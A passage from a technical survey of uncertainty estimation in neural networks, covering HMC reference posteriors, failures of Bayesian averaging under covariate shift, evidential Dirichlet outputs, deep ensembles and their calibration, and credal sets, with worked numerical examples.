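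Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is guaranteed to sample from the true posterior if it runs long enough, while variational inference and the Laplace approximation have no such guarantee. It takes a lot of computation, however, and nobody can be sure how long it needs to run.

### A reference posterior

For years, researchers judged these approximations by their test scores, because they had no good posterior to compare them with. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, set out to produce one regardless of how much computation it took. They used 512 specialised processors to run HMC on a 20-layer image network trained on 40,960 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps on the full data set. They ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and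 kept the next 240. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes over the data.

They then measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced the HMC predictions. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method picks the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) is a sampler that needs little computation and works by adding noise to ordinary training steps. The last column gives accuracy on images corrupted with blur, noise and similar effects.

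| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

On clean images, the Bayesian average was the most accurate of these methods. Deep ensembles, which many researchers had regarded as a non-Bayesian alternative, came closer to it than mean-field variational inference did. The comparison did not include dropout or the Laplace approximation. When detecting pictures of house numbers as out-of-distribution by low confidence, HMC had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble and 0.991 for a specialised detector, so its enormous computation produced only a small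 gain there.

The HMC run is itself an approximation. About 91% of its predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence check, but some individual weights failed it badly, and Izmailov and colleagues say that no test can prove convergence. They also trained every method without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images that practitioners usually use. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier found that Bayesian networks did well only with an artificially sharpened posterior, and Izmailov and colleagues traced that effect largely to augmentation. Their favourable result for the plain posterior therefore applies to training without augmentation.

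These results date from 2021 and remain the standard of comparison. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe full-batch HMC as the gold-standard reference and repeat that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it.

### Why the average fails on corrupted images

To the researchers' surprise, the closest approximation to the posterior had the lowest accuracy on corrupted images (last column of the table), slightly below even a single ordinary network. In the worst case, severe pixelation, the Bayesian average classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

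Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found the mechanism in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. (Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged.) In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is always zero. The weights attached to those pixels always multiply zero and never affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for these weights equals the prior, and each posterior sample contains random values for them.

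The random weights are harmless on clean digits, where the corners are black, but they matter if noise brightens the corners. With 100 noisy pixels of brightness 1 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, each unit in the next layer receives a random addition with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over samples doesn't remove the effect, because the later layers are nonlinear. The MAP solution avoids this problem because its penalty on large weights pushes any weight that doesn't help the fit to zero, so the network ignores the corners whether or not they are black. A deep ensemble averages several such solutions and shares their robustness.

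The same argument applies to any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, including fixed relations between pixels. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to test digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The accuracy of the Bayesian average fell, while that of the MAP solution barely dropped.

These weights resemble the hidden bit in Young's example, because ordinary digits provide no information about them, however many there are. The posterior is correct given the prior, but the prior poorly describes what people believe, since few think that a bright corner should randomly change a 3 into an 8. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a prior with little variance along the directions in which the training inputs barely vary. This prior made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles on most corruptions, though the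 average still did worse than the MAP solution on low-contrast images.

This remedy also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. If every member network has near-zero weights on the corner pixels, accuracy holds when those pixels light up, but the members' predictions barely change, so disagreement between them can't reveal the change in the input.

### The prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee disagreement away from the training data. A common argument for Bayesian networks assumes that networks sampled from the posterior agree where the data constrain them and disagree everywhere else. As a counterexample, suppose a model class contains only two functions, which differ at every input. A moderate amount of data from one region is enough to establish which function is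 right, and then no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even far from the data.

What matters is the prior over functions that the architecture and the prior over weights jointly create. In the limit of infinite width, many networks with Gaussian priors become Gaussian processes, for which exact inference is possible in regression. A Gaussian process has a kernel $k(x, x')$, which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. After one training point $x_1$, observed with noise variance $s^2$, the variance of the function at a new input $x$ is

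$$k(x, x) - \frac{k(x, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + s^2}.$$

With the popular RBF kernel, $k(x, x') = e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$, and $s^2 = 0.1$, the variance is 0.09 at the training point, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. Here uncertainty grows with distance from the data, as is commonly argued. With a periodic kernel of period 3, which assumes that the function repeats, the variance at a distance of 3 is 0.09 again.

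D'Angelo and Henning found that common architectures do not behave like the RBF kernel. In networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, the prior variance already differs between inputs, and the kernel doesn't measure distance. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the exact posterior's uncertainty did not follow the shape of the data, and HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar results. In a test with pairs of digits, the most uncertain digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. These deliberately extreme cases show that the two groups overlap but give little indication of how often.

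Networks with cosine units did behave like the RBF kernel. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested cosine units for this purpose in 2015, after noticing that dropout uncertainty grew far from the data with ReLU units but stayed bounded with saturating units. However, growth far from the data doesn't mean that uncertainty is high in every gap between data points.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty far from the training data. On data from a periodic function, the periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although the results varied considerably between runs. The periodic kernel also gave confident predictions far outside the training range. This confidence is justified if the function really is periodic, but defending it this way means giving up the claim that a Bayesian network recognises unfamiliar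 inputs as such.

Changing the prior over weights is not a simple fix. Izmailov and colleagues tried three different priors on a text classification task and got accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9% on familiar data, which suggests that test accuracy is little help in choosing a prior. Methods that impose a prior over functions require the modeller to specify the region of inputs where it should hold, and unfamiliar inputs are by definition hard to specify. As of 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still call the choice of prior "under-examined".

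### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

All the methods so far except some versions of Laplace need many predictions per input. Training one network to output a second-order distribution directly takes less computation. Gillis and Trappenberg date the two best-known versions of this approach, prior networks and evidential deep learning, to 2018.

The usual output is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over vectors of class probabilities with one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class. Its mean gives class $k$ the probability $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$, and the sum of the parameters acts like a number of observations. For two classes, parameters of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both have a mean of one half, but the first distribution is wide, as for a coin tossed only a few times, and the second is concentrated near one half. One pass through the network yields the prediction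 and, supposedly, its epistemic uncertainty.

Training data contain labels but no correct values for the total evidence, so the network must learn it from the loss on labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2022 that minimising such a loss gives a learner no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. For example, suppose that 70% of the labels for some kind of input are class 1, and compare the Dirichlet parameters (7, 3) with (700, 300). If the loss depends only on the mean prediction, it is the same for both, because both have a mean of 0.7. If the loss is the log loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, it is 0.96 bits for (7, 3) and 0.88 bits for (700, 300). With the mean fixed at 0.7, more concentration always lowers this averaged loss, even if the network has seen only ten examples.

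Designers usually add a penalty that pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet (1, 1). This stops the evidence from growing without limit, but the strength of the penalty then determines how much evidence there is. For a single input that occurs many times, with 70% of its labels in the first class, the averaged log loss plus a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ on each example is minimized exactly by the parameters $1 + 0.7/\lambda$ and $1 + 0.3/\lambda$. The evidence beyond the flat starting point is therefore $1/\lambda$ observations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ that is ten observations, however many labels the network saw.

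The correct Bayesian answer needs $\lambda = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels for that input. This is the weight variational inference gives its KL term. But almost every photograph in a training set occurs once, so to set $\lambda$ properly the designer would have to know how many of the other photographs are relevant to this one, which is what a method for estimating epistemic uncertainty is supposed to find out. Published losses differ in detail from this idealised one, but the example makes clear why critics complain that the approach is sensitive to regularisation.

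Posterior networks, from 2020, fill the gap by assuming that inputs with unfamiliar features provide little evidence for any class. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) describes how they work. An encoder turns the input into a short list of features, and a separate density model for each class estimates how common such features are in that class. The network multiplies this density by the number of training examples in the class to get a virtual count, then adds 1. For example, with three classes of 1,000 examples each, densities of 0.05, 0 and 0 give virtual counts of 50, 0 and 0, and the first class gets a probability of 51/53, or 0.96. If the densities are all 0.0001, the counts are 0.1 each and every class gets a probability of one third. Low density therefore produces low evidence, much as distance produces uncertainty under the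 RBF kernel, but the result depends on whether the encoder gives strange inputs features that are rare in the training data.

Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2025 version of Dirichlet-type outputs by Yoon and Kim that uses a more flexible family of distributions. This flexibility doesn't by itself remove the incentive that Bengs and colleagues identified, because the averaged log loss favours concentration in any family that allows it.

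Caprio and colleagues accept the criticism and no longer use the Dirichlet's spread to measure epistemic uncertainty. They keep the posterior network's ordinary predictive distribution. They train several such networks from different random seeds and form the credal set of all mixtures of their predictions, so differences between the networks indicate epistemic uncertainty. This loses the original advantage of needing only a single pass. The method also assumes, as they acknowledge, that the true data-generating process lies within the set of models that the different seeds produce.

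## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty from the differences between networks trained from different random seeds. It needs no prior over weights, no approximate posterior and no special output layer. Caprio and colleagues used these differences in place of the spread of a Dirichlet distribution. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative to methods such as Monte Carlo dropout in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate them the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, though they are among the most computationally demanding methods to run.

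### The algorithm

The procedure changes very little in ordinary training:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the loss, usually the log loss.
2. Give each of $M$ networks with the same architecture its own random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train every network on the whole training set, shuffled in a different random order. The networks do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
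4. Average the probabilities that the networks output for a new input:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

The original version optionally included adversarial training, which adds a copy of each training example shifted slightly in a direction that increases the loss. This helped on only some data sets, and later studies usually leave it out.

Deep ensembles train each member on the whole training set, unlike the older practice of bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging is useful for models that would otherwise come out identical, but neural networks already differ when they start from different weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

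On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, five networks together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%. Five networks gave nearly nine tenths of the improvement that ten did, in both error and log loss. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits classified pictures of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as the ensemble grew, while Monte Carlo dropout remained highly confident about some letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

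For numerical predictions, each member outputs a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble combines them as Kendall and Gal do with their sampled networks, so its total variance is the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. An older shortcut trains the networks on squared error and reports only the variance of the means. This leaves out the noise, and it gave visibly worse uncertainty estimates on a small test problem. Better uncertainty estimates did not always come with better point predictions. On a data set on building energy use, the ensemble had a lower log loss than dropout (1.38 against 1.99) but a larger typical error (2.09 against 1.66).

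### Different starts, different functions

The training loss, as a function of the weights, has many separate low regions, called basins. Members of a deep ensemble reliably end up in different basins, according to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024). Being in different basins does not guarantee that they make different predictions, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but none of the predictions.

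Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks' predictions as well as their weights. They trained image classifiers from several random starts, then generated more networks around each trained one in four ways: dropout, two kinds of Gaussian fitted to weights from late in training, and steps in random directions. Networks generated around the same solution made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. At the same accuracy, networks from separate starts disagreed on many more images.

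The gap between independent runs and the other methods widened on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, tested them on pictures of house numbers, and measured how far five networks' predictions diverged from their average. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots from a single run, 0.155 for steps in random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussians.

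Part of the reason is that variational inference minimises a KL divergence averaged over weights drawn from $q$. This heavily penalises a $q$ that covers the poor weights between two basins but hardly penalises one that misses a basin, so a simple $q$, such as a single Gaussian, settles in one basin. Dropout and the Laplace approximation start from one trained network and stay near it.

Fort and colleagues also tested the effects of random starting weights and random data order separately. Both made the members differ, but the starting weights mattered more. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues that helps explain this. After a certain point early in training, copies of a network that continue with different data orders stay in regions connected by a straight line of low loss. Ensemble members that share their early training are therefore likely to end up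 in the same basin.

### Shifted data, and one larger network

The first large comparison under distribution shift favoured ensembles. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. Ensembles of ten had the highest accuracy on shifted images and the best calibration at the stronger levels. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but got worse as the corruption increased. On shifted handwritten digits, however, variational inference did best by a wide margin, although it had been the least accurate method on clean ones.

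Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single networks to check whether the ensembles did better simply because they were bigger. The wider networks were no better at medium and strong corruption. Many researchers concluded that disagreement among members gives an ensemble an advantage that a single network can't have.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested that conclusion directly. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly:

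$$U(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\text{variance of the members}}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\text{average } U \text{ of the members}}_{\text{each member's own uncertainty}}.$$

In the earlier table, the five networks give input B class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Its total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.256 comes from disagreement between the networks and 0.244 from the networks' own uncertainty.

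Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones only because the individual members are less certain there. They tested ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. When they compared shifted and ordinary images at the same level of member uncertainty, the differences in disagreement were only a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both.

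They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label) of about 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs in the same ten classes. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their per-image gains of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one.

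This is less surprising because disagreement, under the Brier score, is the improvement that averaging brings over a typical member. The members' average loss exceeds the ensemble's loss by exactly the variance of their predictions, whichever class is correct. On input B, if class 1 is correct, the members have an average score of 0.756 and the ensemble 0.5, and the difference is 0.256 again. An input that one small network handles unreliably is also often one that a larger network handles better.

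Finally, they plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Single networks fell along a line, so accuracy on one set predicted accuracy on the other. Ensembles, including those that mixed different architectures, fell along the same line.

The wider networks in the 2019 study do not contradict this. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters regardless of the effect on performance, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a large network because its score matched the ensemble's, and they concede that training such a network is not always straightforward. The shifted images that Abe and colleagues used still belonged to the training classes. Hofman and colleagues used images from quite different sources and found that separately trained networks were clearly better than a single one at detecting them. The 2022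 results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. They show that ensembles have no special advantage when familiar objects look somewhat different, but not whether disagreement within an ensemble identifies inputs from outside the training classes.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five networks take five times the computation and memory of one, and several methods try to reduce this. BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors that rescale its rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds 2,000 numbers to the shared million. Masksembles is a form of dropout with a few fixed patterns of switched-off units. Each pattern defines a member, and the designer can choose how much the patterns overlap. Packed ensembles divide the layers of one network into groups that do not exchange information,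 so that several small networks run in a single pass. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains subnetworks inside one network to handle several inputs at once. Snapshot ensembles save weights at intervals from a single run in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. In Gillis and Trappenberg's classification, the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods whose members occupy different basins, which favours full, separate networks. Abe and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble, MIMO and Monte Carlo dropout, like full ensembles, did no better on shifted data than their accuracy on unshifted data predicted.

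### Members as samples from the posterior

A Bayesian can read an ensemble's members as samples from the posterior, as Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020. The Bayesian prediction is an average over all plausible weights, and with only five evaluations, one network from each of five basins covers that average better than five from the same basin. The later comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo partly supports their argument, since an ensemble of 50 came closer to the reference predictions than mean-field variational inference did.

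The match with the posterior is imperfect because the algorithm does not sample from it. If one basin attracts 60% of random starts but holds 20% of the posterior probability, an ensemble will give it a weight of about 0.6, because every member counts equally. Each member is also a single point, with no information about the width of its basin. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG fits a Gaussian around each member to represent that width. Fort and colleagues found that sampling around each member added to the benefit of separate starts.

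In an example where Abe and colleagues could compute the exact posterior, its variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after they controlled for noise, but deep ensembles did not show this pattern. They conclude that ensemble members "should not be interpreted as true posterior samples".

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues questioned whether an ensemble should approximate the posterior. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the class is correct and concentrates on the best one as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble keeps averaging over several. When no single network in the class matches the truth, a combination may come closer than the best individual, so an ensemble can outperform exact Bayesian averaging by not concentrating on one network.

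### Members as reruns of training

A frequentist asks how much the prediction would change if someone repeated the whole procedure, including data collection. The bootstrap imitates this by retraining on randomly reweighted copies of the training set. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) proved that under certain conditions, the spread of bootstrap models approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows. They then split the bootstrap spread into one part due to the data weights and another due to the random seed.

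To measure both parts, they trained a small ensemble on each of several reweighted training sets, and an ordinary deep ensemble on the original data. The second and third columns below give average sizes relative to the seed part. The last column is the third divided by one plus the second, which roughly estimates how much of the whole bootstrap spread the deep ensemble recovers.

| Task | Data part | Deep ensemble | Share of whole spread |
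|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

A deep ensemble measures variation due to the seed but not variation due to the data, because all of its members are trained on the same data. Jain and Bates emphasise that the seed accounts for the larger part of the variation. Still, the omitted part is between about a sixth and just over a third of the total, and it is largest for the smallest training set, where a warning about scarce data would be most useful.

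Jain and Bates's theory supports their method less than their measurements do. The proof assumes that the data determine a single best setting of the weights and that training finds it. If that were true, the seed would make no difference and a deep ensemble would have no spread. For example, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one minimum, so runs from different starts reach the same solution however much or little training data there is. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumption is doubtful for deep networks, so the theorem justifies the method's estimate of the uncertainty that comes from the data better than its estimate of the part that ensembles capture.

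On the frequentist reading, the spread of the members' predictions estimates how much one network's prediction would change with a new seed. The averaged prediction would change much less, because averaging divides the variance due to the seed by the number of members. For this reason, Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners may gain more from training additional members than from collecting more data.

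### Randomised priors

A change to the training procedure can turn the members into exact posterior samples, at least in a simple model. Ian Osband and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for reinforcement learning, where an agent needs to explore what it has not yet learned. Take a model $y = wx$ with a standard normal prior on $w$ and noise of variance $s^2$ in the labels. For each member:

1. Draw a weight $w_0$ from the prior.
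2. Add fresh random noise of variance $s^2$ to every training label, giving $\tilde{y}_i$.
3. Find the $w$ that minimises $\sum_i (\tilde{y}_i - w x_i)^2 / s^2 + (w - w_0)^2$.

The solution is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i \tilde{y}_i / s^2 + w_0}{\sum_i x_i^2 / s^2 + 1}.$$

The average of this over the random draws is the posterior mean. If $A$ is the denominator, the label noise contributes a variance of $A - 1$ to the numerator and $w_0$ contributes 1, so the variance of $w$ is $A / A^2 = 1/A$, which is the posterior variance. With $s^2 = 1$ and every $x_i = 1$, the variance is 0.5 after one example and 0.1 after nine. An ordinary ensemble with a penalty that pulls $w$ towards zero has a variance of 0 in both cases.

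The random target $w_0$ makes the members continue to disagree in any direction where the training data provide no information, because each member keeps its own draw there. For neural networks, the designer can add to each trained network a second, randomly initialised network that stays fixed. The anchored ensembles that Gillis and Trappenberg list for 2020 instead pull each member's weights towards its own random draw.

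The exact result requires a model that is linear in its weights, Gaussian noise of known size and a perfect optimiser. Deep networks meet none of these conditions, so for them randomised priors are an approximation motivated by the exact result. Any flaw in the prior also affects their spread. The random weights on MNIST's corner pixels, which reduced the accuracy of exact Bayesian averages, are likewise draws from the prior that the data did not constrain.

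### Cross-validation folds

nnU-Net, a standard tool for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, splits the data into five folds and trains five networks, each on four of the folds. This is done to estimate accuracy, but researchers often also use the networks' disagreement as an uncertainty score, since it requires no further training. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, checked 14 segmentation studies and found that seven called such a collection a deep ensemble, even though its networks are trained on different subsets of the data.

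If all the patients with a rare deformity fall in one fold, one network has never seen the deformity and the other four have. Their disagreement then reflects a gap in that network's training data, not in the full data set. Kirscher and colleagues compared cross-validation ensembles with deep ensembles, using five members each, on three data sets in which several experts had outlined each image. Each cell gives the cross-validation result, then the deep ensemble's, both multiplied by 100.

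| Measure | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the agreed outline (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Error left after referring uncertain cases (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
| Match with disagreement among experts (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |

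The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three data sets. Kirscher and colleagues also report that they detected failures better, but those differences (third row) are small, and they mark none as statistically significant. Cross-validation ensembles tracked the experts' disagreement slightly better on two data sets. The comparison changes the amount of training data as well as the type of ensemble, because each cross-validation network trains on 80% of the data and each deep ensemble member on all of it. Training five networks on the same 80% would show how much of the calibration gain comes from the extra data.

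Kirscher and colleagues hold that cross-validation disagreement mixes epistemic uncertainty with sensitivity to the choice of data. By the frequentist definition, that sensitivity is itself epistemic uncertainty, and a deep ensemble leaves it out because its members all train on the same data. Five-fold cross-validation also fails to measure it correctly, because any two of its networks share three quarters of their training data. For a plain average of $n$ measurements, the variance between the five estimates is on average only a quarter of their true sampling variance. A study that reports ensemble disagreement therefore has to state what varied between the members, since different sources of variation give different quantities.

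### Calibrating the spread

Even when the method of building the ensemble is fixed, the size of the spread depends on settings that engineers choose for other reasons. Heiss and colleagues list batch size, learning rate, weight penalty, dropout rate and initialisation. For instance, too strong a weight penalty usually makes each member's predictions too uncertain and the members too similar to one another. A single temperature cannot correct both errors, because it raises or lowers the confidence of every prediction together.

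Their method, JUCAL, fits two constants on held-out data. Let $f_m$ be the logits of member $m$ and $\bar{f}$ their average over members. The calibrated prediction is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar{f} + c_2\,(f_m - \bar{f})}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature for each member, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the distance between the members and their average. For example, in a two-class task, two members might both give a logit difference of 1 between the classes on a familiar input, but 3 and −1 on an unfamiliar one. Without calibration, the average probabilities of the first class are 0.73 and 0.61. With $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 2$ they become 0.88 and 0.50, so the ensemble is more confident on the input where its members agree and less confident on the one where they disagree.

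On text classification tasks, Heiss and colleagues report that JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. In some cases, an ensemble of five members with JUCAL beat one of 50 with temperature scaling. These are best cases, and they call this version of the paper preliminary.

The method also depends on the members disagreeing. If they agree on an unfamiliar input, the distance $f_m - \bar{f}$ is zero and no value of $c_2$ changes it. Held-out data that resemble the training set contain few unfamiliar inputs, so the fitted $c_2$ reflects how informative disagreement was on familiar ones.

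## What a credal set says

Averaging an ensemble's predictions gives each member a weight, usually the same one. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions with no weights attached. "Convex" means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so the probability of any event has a smallest and a largest value within it.

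The philosopher Isaac Levi began to defend such sets in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he required the set to be non-empty and convex, and he required a person who learns something new to update every distribution in it by ordinary conditioning. He required convexity because he thought someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any compromise between them, and he took the compromises to be their weighted averages. *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), by the statistician Peter Walley, built a full theory of statistics on sets of probabilities, and its influence made "imprecise probability" the usual name for the field.

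In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi distinguishes between a person who has a definite probability that nobody has measured exactly and a person whose evidence supports no definite probability. His sets describe the second person, and no distribution in the set has to be the correct one. Machine learning researchers usually assume instead that each input has a true distribution over the classes, and they want the set to contain it. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, therefore evaluate a method by its coverage, the share of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution.

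Convexity fits Levi's reading better than a reading in which each probability in the set is a candidate for the true chance. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. The convex set runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so it includes 0.5. For Levi, 0.5 is a reasonable compromise for predicting the next toss, even though it cannot be the coin's true chance of heads.

### Lower and upper probability

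For an event $A$, such as "the class is 1 or 2", the lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the credal set $\mathcal{K}$ gives it:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{K}} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{K}} p(A).$$

A distribution in the set that gives $A$ its lowest probability also gives "not $A$" its highest, so $\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$. The lower probabilities of all events therefore determine the upper ones.

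Suppose three networks make these predictions for one input, and the credal set is their convex hull, which contains the three predictions and all mixtures of them.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Network 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Network 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lower probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Upper probability | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

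A mixture's probability for an event always lies between those of the members, so the smallest and largest entries in each column are the lower and upper probabilities.

Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. Classes 1 and 2 each have a lower probability of 0.1, but the lower probability of "class 1 or 2" is 0.4, because no distribution in the set gives both classes 0.1 at once. The gap $1 - \underline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$, which is always zero for a single distribution, measures how far the evidence leaves $A$ open. For "class 1 or 2" it is $1 - 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.5$.

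### The hull and the interval set

The convex hull is one of two common ways to turn members into a credal set. The other keeps only each class's lower and upper probability and admits every distribution within those limits. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval set because it is easy to compute from any group of predictions. The lower probability of an event is then the larger of two values, the sum of the lower limits of the classes in the event and 1 minus the sum of the upper limits of the other classes. For "class 1 or 2" that gives $\max(0.1 + 0.1,\; 1 - 0.6) = 0.4$, the same as before.

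But the interval set is larger than the hull. The distribution (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) satisfies all three intervals, although no mixture of the three networks produces it. Only network 1 gives class 1 a probability as high as 0.6, so a mixture that reaches 0.6 must consist entirely of network 1, which gives class 2 a probability of 0.3. On the triangle of all three-class distributions, the hull is a smaller triangle that covers 19% of the area, and the interval set is a hexagon that covers 37%.

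The intervals don't record how the classes' probabilities vary together. Consider a bet that pays 1.4 if the class is 2, pays 0.4 if it is 3, and costs 0.6 if it is 1. Its expected value is 0.1 under network 1, 0.9 under network 2 and 0.2 under network 3, so it is positive under every distribution in the hull. Under (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which is in the interval set but not in the hull, the expected value is −0.1. Someone who accepts only bets with a positive expected value under every plausible distribution would take this one with the hull and refuse it with the interval set.

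With three classes, every event is a single class or the complement of one, so the intervals preserve the lower and upper probabilities of all events. With four or more classes, they may not. Suppose the classes are husky, wolf, tabby and lynx, and two networks predict (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4). Both give the dog family a probability of 0.5. But every class has the interval 0.1 to 0.4, so the interval set allows the dog family any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Because the interval set contains the hull, it can only widen the bounds.

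### What a credal set is not

A distribution over distributions, such as a posterior or a Dirichlet, assigns weights to the candidates, while a credal set does not. If the three networks in the table have equal weights, the probability that class 1's true chance exceeds 0.5 is one third. The credal set implies only that it might exceed 0.5. If four more networks are trained and all reproduce network 1's prediction, the average probability of class 1 rises from 0.33 to 0.49, but the credal set stays the same. A single network that disagrees with the rest can also determine one end of the set's range. On input C in the earlier table of five networks, where four gave 0.5 and one gave 0.9, the average is 0.58 and the credal set runs from 0.5 to 0.9.

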